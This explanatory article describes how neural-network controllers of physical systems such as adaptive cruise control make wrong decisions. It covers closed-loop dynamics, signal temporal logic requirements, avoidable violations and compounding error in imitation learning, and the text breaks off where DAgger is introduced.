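# Why Neural Network Controllers of Physical Systems Make Wrong Control Decisions

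## The control loop and how its behaviour is specified

A neural network controller is a deep neural network (DNN) that controls a physical machine. Several times a second, it reads measurements of the machine and its surroundings and outputs a command, such as an acceleration for a car or a cooling-water flow for a power station. A faulty controller can steer a car into danger even when no part of the car has broken. Researchers in software engineering, control theory and formal verification study how such faults arise, how they lead to dangerous behaviour, and how engineers can find them in time.

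A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a physical process together with the software that controls it. The physical part, such as a car, is called the plant. Sensors send measurements from the plant to the software, and actuators (a throttle, a brake, a valve) carry out the software's commands. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, collected simulation models of nine such systems: three driving assistants, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, an engine's fuel control, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each model came with a conventional controller, and the researchers trained neural networks to replace it. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is the easiest of the nine to follow.

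### One turn of the loop

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at the speed its driver has set. If the car in front is too close, ACC keeps a distance from it instead. Researchers call the car with ACC the ego car and the one in front the lead car. The version they commonly use is from MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, an example for Simulink, the company's tool for building models of machines from blocks. A radar on the ego car measures the gap and the relative speed. Every 0.1 seconds the controller outputs an acceleration between −3 and 2 m/s², and the car responds with a lag of about half a second.

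The example starts with the lead car 40 m ahead and doing 25 m/s (90 km/h). The ego car is doing 20 m/s and its driver has asked for 30. The model defines the safe distance as 10 m plus whatever the ego car covers in 1.4 seconds, so at this moment it is 38 m. The first cycle then goes like this:

1. The radar reports a gap of 40 m, with the lead car pulling away at 5 m/s.
2. There are 2 m to spare, so the controller commands full acceleration, 2 m/s².
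3. Because of the lag, the ego car gains only about 0.02 m/s in the next tenth of a second. The lead car is still faster, and the gap opens by half a metre.
4. The radar reports 40.5 m, and the controller decides again.

Each pass through step 2 is one control decision, and fifty seconds of driving takes 500 of them.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, put the same thing in symbols. Let $u(t)$ be the signal from outside (here the lead car's position and speed), $y(t)$ the state of the plant, and $c(t)$ the control decision. Then

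$$c(t) = C(u(t),\, y(t)), \qquad \dot{y}(t) = M(y(t),\, c(t)),$$

where $C$ is the controller and $M$ the plant. The decision depends on the state and the state depends on the decision, which is what engineers mean by a closed loop. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph receives the same next photograph as it would have anyway. A controller that brakes late receives a smaller gap as its next input, and its own lateness made the gap smaller. (Whether an error of this sort then grows or dies away depends on the plant and the controller together.)

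### The controller as a network

The simplest DNN controller, and the one that most of this research uses, is a fully connected network. It takes the vector of readings $x_0$ and passes it through $L$ hidden layers, of which the $i$-th computes

$$x_i = \sigma(W_i x_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Here $W_i$ is a matrix of weights, $b_i$ a vector of biases, and $\sigma$ a non-linear function applied to every entry, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The control decision is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Any rule the network follows, such as braking when the gap is short, is spread across the weights rather than written in a line of code, so an engineer cannot read it directly.

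These networks are tiny by the standards of modern AI. The two ACC controllers that Lyu and colleagues built each have three hidden layers, with 15 neurons per layer in one and 30 in the other, giving 450 and 1,800 weights between the hidden layers. Song and colleagues used a larger network, described on their benchmark's website under the heading *concrete example*. It has five inputs (set speed, gap, relative speed, current safe distance and own speed) and hidden layers of 64, 128, 256 and 64 neurons, or roughly 58,000 weights. Its last two layers squash and rescale the result to keep the command within fixed limits.

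The conventional controllers that such networks replace are mostly of two types. A PID controller adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error (the difference between the desired and actual values), its integral over time and its rate of change. In Song and colleagues' steam condenser, a PID controller sets the flow of cooling water to hold the pressure steady. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to forecast its behaviour over a short period, chooses the commands with the best forecast, and repeats the process at the next step. The MathWorks cruise control uses MPC with a linear model of the two cars.

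Engineers use neural networks because three tuned numbers or a linear model can be too crude for a complicated plant, whereas a network can in principle learn almost any relation between readings and commands. Running a network also takes less computation than MPC, because MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step and a network only multiplies and adds. However, Song and colleagues found that their networks did not always outperform the conventional controllers, and that several did poorly where the controller had more than one output or had to balance competing requirements.

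*An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (2026) found that AI-enabled controllers rely heavily on discrete dynamics, meaning parts that update in steps.

### Two ways to train one

In imitation, the engineer runs an existing controller through many drives and records its inputs and commands. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights until its commands come close to the recorded ones. This is ordinary supervised learning, so it needs a controller to learn from, and the network copies that controller's mistakes too. The recordings are also finite. Tran and Xiang (2020) point out in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that engineers expect the network to generalise from them to new inputs, usually with no assurance that it will do so safely.

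Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The network drives a simulated plant, a formula (the reward) scores every step, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards commands that earn more in the long run. MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control* does this for the same two cars. DDPG, short for deep deterministic policy gradient, trains two networks side by side: an actor, which chooses the acceleration, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Training runs for 500 drives of up to a minute each, with the lead car starting at a random distance. The reward at step $t$ is

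$$r_t = -(0.1\,e_t^2 + u_{t-1}^2) + M_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the difference between a reference speed and the ego car's speed, $u_{t-1}$ is the previous acceleration command, and $M_t$ is 1 if $e_t^2 \le 0.25$ and 0 otherwise. So the network earns most by staying near the reference speed without using the pedals much. The reference speed is the driver's set speed while the gap is safe, and otherwise the lead car's speed or the set speed, whichever is lower.

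The gap does not appear in that formula and affects the reward only by switching the reference speed. If an ego car is 20 m behind a lead car, both are doing 25 m/s, and the safe distance is 45 m, the ego car gets the full reward of 1 at every step as long as it matches the lead car's speed. Dropping back to a safe distance would reduce its reward. The simulation does end the drive if the gap reaches zero, so there is some pressure against a crash. The reward in *concrete example* includes a separate penalty whenever the ego car fails to keep the safe distance, so it encourages different driving, although both rewards look reasonable for the same car.

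### Networks that perceive

A car may contain neural networks that do not control it. A perception network, for example, turns a camera image into a description, such as "car, 40 m ahead". A control network then turns the description into an acceleration. An end-to-end network does both jobs, turning an image into a steering angle or a braking command.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, exclude perception networks from their study because engineers can test and debug them in isolation, for example by measuring whether a car really was 40 m away. That is fair for a simple detector, although Tran and Xiang observe that even specifying what a perception network should do is hard once it is part of a larger system. The difficulty is worse with an end-to-end network, because it need not produce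 an intermediate description that can be compared with the road. An observer who sees only its commands therefore cannot easily tell whether it failed to detect the car or detected it but output the wrong command.

### From fault to harm

Faults, wrong control decisions, violations and harm are easy to confuse. A fault is a defect in the controller. A wrong control decision is a command the controller should not have given in that situation. A violation is a run of the whole system that breaks a stated requirement on the plant. Harm is injury or damage.

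In the usual account, which Lyu and colleagues give for badly tuned weights, some neurons produce wrong values, these distort the network's output, and the resulting decisions propagate through the run until the system fails. Their example is an adaptive cruise control (ACC) run in which the gap to the car ahead falls below the required 10 m at some time $\tau$. The wrong decisions must have come before $\tau$, and often no single decision caused the failure. The car got too close because the controller did not slow it down enough over some stretch of time.

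This sequence can also stop at any point. A fault may affect only readings that the car never encounters. The controller may correct a weak braking command with a firm one a tenth of a second later. A car can violate a 30 m/s speed requirement by reaching 30.1 m/s without hurting anyone.

A violation can occur even when the controller has made no mistake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 46 m apart, 1 m more than the safe distance, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The ego car can brake at only 3 m/s². Even if it brakes fully from the same instant, it will be closer than the safe distance within two seconds. So a violation counts against the controller only if some other sequence of commands would have avoided it. Engineers judge controllers by these avoidable violations, mainly because nobody can tell whether a single acceleration command, taken alone, was right.

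Faults can get in at several places:

- The training data may lack a situation, such as a lead car that brakes hard.
- The reward may pay for something other than what the engineer wanted, as a cruise-control reward with no term for the gap might.
- The weights may be badly tuned even though data and reward are sound, for instance because training stopped too early.
- The numerical implementation may differ from the network that the engineers trained, typically because they rounded its weights to fit a small on-board computer.
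- The interface to the plant may deliver speeds in km/h to a network trained on m/s, or apply commands later than the simulator did.

### Stating the requirement

The requirement "keep a safe distance" is too vague to test because it does not specify how far, for how long, or whether a brief lapse matters. The usual remedy is signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language that Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* for signals that vary continuously. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain STL as an extension of an older logic for discrete sequences of states, to which it adds real-valued signals and explicit time limits.

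The smallest STL formula is an inequality about the signal at one instant, such as "gap ≥ 10". Formulas combine with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and with three operators that refer to time:

- $\square_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "always", holds if $\varphi$ is true at every instant from $a$ to $b$ seconds ahead.
- $\lozenge_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "eventually", holds if $\varphi$ is true at one instant or more in that interval.
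- $\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$, "until", holds if $\varphi_2$ becomes true at some instant in the interval and $\varphi_1$ is true all the way up to it.

The other operators can be defined using "until". "Eventually $\varphi$" means "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" means that "not $\varphi$" never happens. Time limits matter in practice because without one, a car could take a week to restore its distance and still satisfy "the car eventually restores its distance". The operators can also be nested. For example, a later paper by Maler and Ničković gives a requirement that the size of a signal $x$ must always stay below 6 and, whenever a trigger fires, must fall below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300.

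Knowing that a run satisfies or violates a formula does not show by how much, so STL also has a robustness value, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) credits this way of measuring temporal requirements to Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and to Fages and Rizk. The value of an inequality is its margin, so "gap ≥ 10" has the value 2 when the gap is 12. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over its interval, and "eventually" the largest. For "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$", each candidate instant gets the smaller of $\varphi_2$'s value there and $\varphi_1$'s lowest value up to then, and the result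 is the largest of these.

Other definitions exist. *RTAMT* (2025) describes one that measures how far a signal would have to shift in time to change the verdict, along with software that computes such values. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the definition that uses minima and maxima is the most common in testing and monitoring. A value of exactly 0 does not show whether the signal satisfies or violates the specification.

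### The cruise-control requirement, worked through

The ACC requirement that Lyu and colleagues use is

$$\square_{[0,50]}\,(d_{rel} \ge d_{safe} + 1.4\,v_{ego} \;\wedge\; v_{ego} \le 30).$$

In words: at every moment of the first 50 seconds, the gap $d_{rel}$ is at least a constant plus 1.4 times the ego car's speed, and that speed is at most 30 m/s. Take the constant $d_{safe}$ to be 10 m, the standstill spacing in the MathWorks model. (MathWorks uses the name "safe distance" for the whole sum.)

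Here are three moments from an imagined drive.

| Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance margin | Speed margin | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 60 − 45 = 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 28 | 50 − 49.2 = 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 43 | 25 | 43 − 45 = −2 | 5 | −2 |

The value of "and" is the smaller margin in each row, and the value of "always" is the smallest entry in the last column. If nothing worse happens elsewhere in the drive, the drive's robustness value is −2, which means the car violated the requirement by as much as 2 m.

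That number is useful, but its size depends on the units. The 5 in the first row is a speed and the −2 in the last is a distance, yet the rules compare them directly. If speeds were in km/h, the first row's speed margin would be 18 and its entry would change from 5 to 15. The sign would stay the same, but a ranking of drives from safest to least safe might change.

Bartocci and colleagues also state a guarantee for positive values when each inequality in the formula compares one variable with a constant. Any other run that stays closer to this one than the robustness value at every instant then satisfies the formula too. The distance inequality in the ACC requirement mixes two variables, so the guarantee holds only for smaller differences between runs. In the second row the margin is 0.8, but a gap 0.4 m shorter and a speed 0.4 m/s higher together reduce it by 0.96, which violates the requirement.

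The formula can also be a poor description of safe driving. Lyu and colleagues call the term $1.4\,v_{ego}$ the braking distance, but in the MathWorks model 1.4 is a time gap in seconds, so the term is the distance the car covers in that time. At 25 m/s that is 35 m, while stopping at the model's maximum braking of 3 m/s² takes about 104 m. A car that is meeting the requirement can therefore still hit a lead car that stops instantly. The formula also leaves no margin when a driver sets the cruise control to 30 m/s, so the slightest overshoot is a violation.

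A different formula can reverse the verdict on the same drive. Lyu and colleagues also test ACC against a more forgiving requirement,

$$\square_{[0,45]}\,(d_{rel} < 12 + 1.4\,v_{ego} \;\rightarrow\; \lozenge_{[0,5]}\,(d_{rel} \ge 12 + 1.4\,v_{ego})),$$

which lets the car come too close provided that it restores the distance within five seconds. By this formula the car is already too close in the table's second row, where it needs 51.2 m and has 50. Suppose that within five seconds of first coming too close it passes through the third row, with its gap of 43 m, and then slows to 20 m/s while the gap stays at 43 m. It now needs 40 m and has 3 to spare. If it keeps its distance from then on, the drive satisfies the second requirement, although its robustness value under the first is still −2.

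## Why control decisions are judged by what the plant does

Both cruise-control requirements concern the gap and the ego car's speed. Neither covers acceleration, although the controller outputs only an acceleration command. Engineers can test an image classifier by comparing its outputs with the correct labels. Lyu and colleagues gave three reasons in 2025 why it does not work to test a controller in a similar way, by writing down the right command for every situation and comparing the network's output with it. Their comparison was with DeepFault, a tool that looks for faulty neurons in a classifier by recording which neurons are active when it mislabels an image.

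Unlike a classifier, which DeepFault can examine by itself, a controller has to be examined together with its plant, because the effect of a command depends on what the plant does with it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes an example in the driving networks that accompanied a research challenge. Each network could choose to brake, but in the simulator "brake" only lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simpler controller then brought the car to that target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" would lower the target to 15 m/s and the car would speed up, but an engineer who tested the network alone would have seen only the command to brake.

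DeepFault also judges each output separately, whereas a cruise controller usually fails through a run of commands.

Finally, DeepFault needs the correct label for every image, but nobody has a correct label for a control decision. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

### Two ways to slow down

Suppose the ego car is travelling at 25 m/s, 60 m behind a lead car moving at a steady 20 m/s. The stricter requirement is a gap of at least 45 m at 25 m/s, so there are 15 m to spare. The controller has to slow the car by 5 m/s before the gap gets too short. Here are two ways to do that, ignoring the car's half-second lag.

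| | Brake at once | Wait, then brake |
|---|---|---|
| Command from 0 to 2 s | −1 m/s² | 0 |
| Command from 2 to 4 s | −1 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| Command from 4 to 5 s | −1 m/s² | 0 |
| Gap at 5 s | 47.5 m | 45 m |
| Smallest spare distance on the way | 8.52 m | 4.55 m |

Both drives satisfy the requirement throughout. At the first instant, the controllers receive identical readings, but one commands −1 m/s² and the other commands 0. Neither command is a mistake, though a passenger might prefer the gentler drive.

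Whether a command of 0 is acceptable also depends on what the controller does later. If the controller keeps commanding 0, the spare distance shrinks by half a metre every cycle. After 29 such commands, the gap is 45.5 m, and the car can still meet the requirement by braking at its full 3 m/s². After 30, even full braking leaves it about 11 cm short at the worst moment.

So researchers judge a controller's commands by their results. In their 2024 work on repairing controllers, Lyu and colleagues infer that a controller is behaving correctly if the system satisfies its specification, and that the controller has made a wrong decision if the system doesn't. They score a controller by the share of tests in which the system satisfies the specification, which they call the correctness measure.

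Seshia (2017) gave the same advice earlier for perception networks in *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, under the slogan "Go System Level". For an automatic emergency brake, Seshia specifies only that the car must stay more than a certain distance from any object, and leaves the image classifier out of the requirement. To find out when the classifier matters, Seshia analyses the system once as if the classifier were always right and once as if it were always wrong. A mislabelled image can affect whether the car meets the requirement only in situations where the two analyses disagree.

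### The case for checking the network alone

The thirty commands also show that a control decision has a label of a sort, which is a range of acceptable commands that depends on the state. At the start, with a gap of 60 m, every command the controller can give is acceptable. After 29 commands of 0, another 0 is wrong, and anyone who knows the gap, the speeds and the strength of the brakes can work that out without a simulation. If the lead car keeps to 20 m/s, the acceptable commands at that moment run from −3 to about −0.63 m/s², because anything gentler leaves too little room for full braking from the next cycle onwards.

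Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, build a method on this. They call the set of permitted commands in each state a control envelope, and their running example is ACC. The method has two steps:

1. From the equations of motion, prove that the ego car never hits the car in front as long as every command comes from the envelope.
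2. Check the network by itself, to confirm that its output lies inside the envelope for every reading from which the car can still stay safe.

If both steps succeed, the car is safe on a drive of any length. The second step took between 47 and 300 seconds for the ACC networks, and it either succeeded or listed every region of readings where the network failed. A simulated drive covers only one sequence of readings, so no number of drives gives the same assurance. The check needs no simulator, so an engineer can run it as soon as training ends and after every change to the weights. Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

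I think this is the best argument against requiring whole-system tests, but it weakens the system-level view less than it seems to.

The envelope comes from a requirement on the plant, and the first step is a proof about the whole loop. Teuber and colleagues write that analysing a network in isolation cannot justify the safety of the system, because it leaves out the feedback. The first step also needs a plant model simple enough to prove things about. In Teuber and colleagues' ACC model, for example, the front car never changes speed. Nobody can derive an envelope this way without access to the plant's equations. Lyu and colleagues treat the plant as a black box, partly because it may contain confidential components from other companies.

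The link between component and system can also be weaker, such as a probabilistic one. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) put a perception network's measured error rates into a probabilistic model of a whole robot. They use the model to choose a controller that meets requirements such as a 90% chance of finishing a journey without a collision.

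Imitation learning provides labels more directly, because the controller's outputs can be compared with the teacher's commands. This comparison is much quicker than simulating a drive for each test. Lyu and colleagues somewhat overstate their case. They trained their own eight controllers with variants of backpropagation that fit a network's outputs to given targets, so targets of some kind must have existed.

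The trouble is that a network can depart from its teacher and still be safe. If the teacher brakes at once, a network that waits for two seconds is off by 1 m/s² at the start, which is a fifth of the whole range of commands, and yet it keeps its distance. (Researchers have since measured how often the two kinds of test disagree, by running both on the same networks.)

The teacher can also be wrong. Song and colleagues ran four search programs that look for inputs on which a controller violates its safety requirement. The best program found a violation by the conventional ACC controller in 16 of 30 attempts. For the steam condenser's PID controller, all four programs found a violation in every attempt, on the first simulation. The same programs found no violations by the three networks that Song and colleagues had trained for the condenser by reinforcement learning. An engineer who scored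 those networks against the PID controller's commands would have penalized them for departing from commands that led to violations.

### Violations that are not the controller's fault

A violation shows that the controller made a wrong decision only if another decision would have prevented it. A car travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25²/(2 × 8), or about 39 m, to stop. If an obstacle appears 30 m ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit it at about 12 m/s even if the controller brakes immediately. If five tests in a suite of 100 are like this, a perfect controller would have a correctness measure of 0.95.

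*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 literature review, reports that most of the studies it covers did not consider whether a failure was avoidable.

Prebet and colleagues exclude in advance any starting state from which a crash is unavoidable. They require that the ego car would stop more than a car's length behind the front car if the front car braked as hard as it can and the ego car braked only as hard as it can be relied on to.

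*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro et al., 2020) describes a way to check, after a simulated crash, whether the car could have avoided it. The method rewinds the simulation by the car's minimum reaction time and reruns it with either different settings for the driving software or a cautious substitute driver. If the car now avoids the crash, the method classes the failure as avoidable. The rewind is short because an earlier restart could produce a completely different drive. But a car that has been approaching too fast for ten seconds may already be unable to avoid the crash when the rerun begins. The method would then class the failure as unavoidable, even though the controller could have slowed down earlier.

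Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid this by going back to the start of the run. They divide the controller's possible inputs and outputs into small cells, which turns the controller into a finite table, and then search for changes to the table that would make the run satisfy its STL specification. They identify the cause as a minimal set of entries whose replacement would achieve this. If the search finds no such set, they conclude with high confidence that the controller did not cause the violation. The search would find no such set for the obstacle at 30 m, but it would replace some of the thirty commands of 0 with braking. The method needs an exact, deterministic model of the system, and Lu and colleagues demonstrated it on a simple standard problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley.

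An approach that takes less work is to calculate whether the car had enough room to avoid the crash. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used language models to generate traffic situations in which a simulated car crashes. They call a crash avoidable if, at some instant in its last two seconds, the car had 5 m of room to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance, $v^2/(2a) + 1.5$ m, where $v$ is its speed and $a$, its braking deceleration, is set to 6.5 m/s². By this test, about 40% of the crashes were avoidable in one of their two set-ups and 80% in the other. They chose the thresholds themselves and regard the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault. At 25 m/s their formula gives a stopping distance of 49.6 m, but assuming a deceleration of 8 m/s² would reduce it to 40.6 m, so 45 m of clear road would be enough only with the stronger brakes.

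Judging a collision also depends on what the controller could have known. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable only if the car's sensors detected the other object for long enough beforehand. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) distinguishes avoidability from responsibility. To decide responsibility, researchers have used conditions such as whether the car under test was moving, or whether the object it hit was in front of it. For example, a controller might be able to avoid a car that runs into it from behind, but few people would blame it for failing to.

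Sometimes the fault lies in the simulator. Prebet and colleagues trained a network to follow another car on a highway and found 538 crashes, all of which it could have avoided by braking. With a second network, they found 181 cases in one version of the simulation and 40 in another where the car crashed even under emergency braking, although they had proved that braking would keep it safe. The simulator's time step caused these emergency-braking crashes. A simulator that moves a car through each step at the speed it had when the step began will overstate its braking distance. For a car braking from 25 m/s at 5 m/s², the true distance is 62.5 m, but a simulator taking ten steps a second gives 63.75 m. With finer steps, the crashes under emergency braking disappeared, but in almost all of these cases the car still crashed under the network's control, so the network was also at fault.

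They assumed that their mathematical model was right and the simulator was wrong, and they acknowledge that this is not always so. When a proof and a simulation disagree, an engineer has to find out which one matches how the car behaves.

### Requirements that a bad controller can meet

A controller can satisfy its specification and still make wrong decisions. One reason is that a bad decision may affect the plant too little to violate the specification. Suppose the controller that brakes at once mistakenly commands full acceleration for one cycle, two seconds in. The car ends that cycle 0.3 m/s faster than it should be, with several metres to spare, and the drive still passes.

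The robustness value would not reveal the mistake either. It measures only the worst moment of the drive, which here is the start, when the car is 5 m/s below the speed limit of 30, so the value is 5 with or without the mistake. Whether the mistake should count as a fault depends on the purpose of the test. It made no difference on this drive, but the same command would have caused a violation with half a metre to spare.

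A more serious problem is a specification that omits a requirement. A car that never moves satisfies the stricter ACC requirement. If it starts 40 m behind a lead car that drives away, its gap is always at least 30 m more than the 10 m it needs, and its speed is 30 m/s below the limit, so its robustness value is 30. The sensible drive scored only 5, so an engineer who ranked controllers by robustness alone would choose the parked car.

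Song and colleagues reduce this risk by using five types of specification. The table gives their versions for ACC over a 50-second drive.

| Type | Pattern | ACC version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | $\square_I\,\varphi$ | The gap is never below the safe distance |
| Soft safety | $\square_I\,\varphi$, scored by degree | The speed is never above the driver's set speed |
| Steady state | $\lozenge_I\,\square_{I'}\,\varphi$ | At some point the gap exceeds the safe distance by at least 0.2 m, and it stays that way for 40 s |
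| Resilience | $\square_I(\varphi \rightarrow \lozenge_{I'}\,\psi)$ | Whenever the gap drops below that level, it recovers within 1 s |
| Liveness | $\lozenge_I\,\varphi$ | The speed reaches 1 m/s at some moment |

Hard and soft safety requirements share a pattern, but a controller must never break a hard one, while for a soft one Song and colleagues measure the average and largest deviation. Under a soft requirement, a car that touches 30.1 m/s gets a slightly worse score instead of failing. The average covers the whole drive, so small lapses can change it even when they don't change the robustness value.

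Steady-state requirements identify controllers that never settle. The PID controllers for the steam condenser and the water tank did poorly on these requirements because their outputs oscillated. Resilience requirements test whether a controller recovers from a disturbance. A controller that recovers well can still be unsafe, as in automatic parking, where one of the networks did so but broke the hard safety requirement.

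The parked car meets the first four types of requirement because it keeps its distance, never speeds, stays steady and has nothing to recover from. It fails only liveness, which Song and colleagues included to catch controllers that meet the safety requirements passively. They use liveness for the three driving assistants and the rocket. It matters less for a steam condenser, because a controller that does nothing will let the pressure drift from its target and fail the other requirements.

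Song and colleagues conclude that none of their controllers was overcautious, because all of them passed the liveness test. For ACC this is weak evidence, because the test's threshold is so low. A car that briefly rolls forward at walking pace and then stands still for the rest of the 50 seconds meets all five specifications.

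## Mathematical analysis of how control errors grow or fade

Whether a slightly wrong command leads to a violation depends largely on whether the closed loop then amplifies or shrinks the error. An engineer can work this out on paper for cruise control.

### Offset and slope

Suppose the lead car holds a steady speed and the ego car should stay a fixed distance behind it. Let the shortfall $e$ be the desired gap minus the actual gap, in metres. If the ego car responds to commands at once, its acceleration equals $\ddot{e}$, the second derivative of the shortfall.

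If the right command is 0 but the network outputs 0.1 m/s² regardless of the gap, the error is only a fiftieth of the network's range. But then $\ddot{e} = 0.1$ and $e = 0.05\,t^2$, so after 20 seconds the car is 20 m too close.

A sensible controller reacts to the gap, though. Suppose the network also brakes by 0.05 m/s² for every metre of shortfall, and by another 0.3 m/s² for every m/s at which the gap is closing. (Engineers call the reaction to closing speed damping, and without it the car would swing back and forth.) With the same constant error,

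$$\ddot{e} = 0.1 - 0.05\,e - 0.3\,\dot{e}.$$

The shortfall settles where the correction cancels the error, at 0.1/0.05 = 2 m.

A network with no constant error may still react with the wrong sign in some region of readings, so that it accelerates when the car is too close. Without damping, the error then follows $\ddot{e} = 0.05\,e$. If the car starts 1 m too close with the gap initially steady, the shortfall in metres is $\cosh(\sqrt{0.05}\,t)$, which reaches 4.7 m after 10 seconds.

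| Shortfall after | 5 s | 10 s | 20 s | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error, no reaction to the gap | 1.3 m | 5 m | 20 m | Keeps growing |
| Constant error, right reaction | 0.7 m | 1.6 m | 2.1 m | Settles at 2 m |
| No constant error, wrong reaction | 1.7 m | 4.7 m | 44 m | Keeps growing |

The constant error is an offset, and the reaction per metre is the slope of the network's output. If the slope is right, halving the offset halves the final shortfall. If the slope is wrong, the shortfall keeps growing, and a smaller initial error only delays this. A car that starts 10 cm too close takes about 10 seconds longer to reach the same distance than one that starts 1 m too close. Damping only slows the growth, so the shortfall eventually doubles every 6 seconds instead of every 3.

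An engineer who compares a network's commands with a teacher's recorded commands can easily miss a wrong slope. If the teacher drives so well that its shortfall never exceeds 10 cm, the wrong-sign network differs from it by at most 0.01 m/s² on those recordings. The network that settles safely at 2 m has ten times that error, so a ranking by prediction error would rate the dangerous network as the better one.

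The slope can also differ from one state to another. A ReLU network's output is made of linear pieces, each with its own slope, so the same network may correct a shortfall of 5 m but amplify one of 15 m.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give a general version of this calculation. Let $\delta x_t$ be the system's deviation from the teacher's drive at step $t$, and $\delta u_t$ the error in the command. For small deviations,

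$$\delta x_{t+1} \approx (A_t + B_t K_t)\,\delta x_t + B_t\,\delta u_t,$$

where $A_t$ describes how the plant carries a deviation forward by itself, $B_t$ how it responds to commands, and $K_t$ is the slope of the teacher's controller. If the state is a single number and the bracket is always 0.9, a command error that adds 0.1 per step builds up to a deviation of 1 and no further. If the bracket is 1.1, the deviation passes 116 after 50 steps. A network whose slope differs from the teacher's makes an error $\delta u_t$ that itself changes with the deviation, which can turn a bracket of 0.9 into one of 1.1.

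One remedy, proposed in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026), is to train the network on the teacher's slopes as well as its commands. The paper bounds the deviation by the network's error on the teacher's drive times a plant-dependent gain, $\frac{L_a}{\beta}(e^{\beta t}-1)$. For positive $\beta$, this bound grows exponentially even if the actual deviation fades, so a large bound doesn't show that a controller is unstable.

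### Delay

A correct reaction can also come too late. Suppose slow sensors or a slow computer make the car carry out each command $\tau$ seconds after the readings it is based on. The controller then corrects for $e(t-\tau)$, which for a short delay is roughly $e - \tau\dot{e}$. It brakes too little while the gap is closing and too much while the gap is opening, which reduces the damping.

For the well-behaved controller above, the exact equation gives a delay limit of about 3.3 seconds, beyond which the car's swings grow instead of dying out. A network that reacted ten times as strongly to both the gap and the closing speed would reduce the final shortfall from 2 m to 20 cm, but its delay limit would be only about 0.5 seconds.

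Comparing commands with a teacher's would not reveal this problem, because the network gives the right command for every reading. A strong controller tuned in a simulator without delay may oscillate in the car with the same weights.

### How mistakes add up in imitation learning

These calculations need the plant's equations. Imitation learning researchers have studied what follows from the network's error rate on the teacher's recordings alone. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting penalty for poor control can grow with the square of the task's length.

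Suppose a drive has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 if the car is too close). In states that the teacher visits, the network picks a different action from the teacher's with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The outline of the argument is as follows:

1. Until its first mistake, the network sees only states that the teacher would have visited. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.
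2. After that mistake the car may be in a state that the recordings don't cover. Assume the worst, that every remaining step costs 1.
3. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives $\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,T(T+1)/2$, which is of order $\varepsilon T^2$.

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, $\varepsilon T^2$ is 10, and the sum in step 3 is about 5. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected cost would be 0.1.

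The quadratic growth can happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous output. One mistake makes the following outputs wrong too, until another mistake happens to cancel it. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, the paper's formula for this example gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

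The bound is still a worst case, because step 2 assumes that the network never recovers, and a cruise controller with the right slope usually would recover. The bound also becomes useless on long drives, because at ten decisions a second and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it reaches the highest possible cost after 100 seconds.

### Corrections on the network's own states

Ross and Bagnell's bound uses the network's error rate on states that the teacher reaches. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), that trains the network on states it reaches itself:

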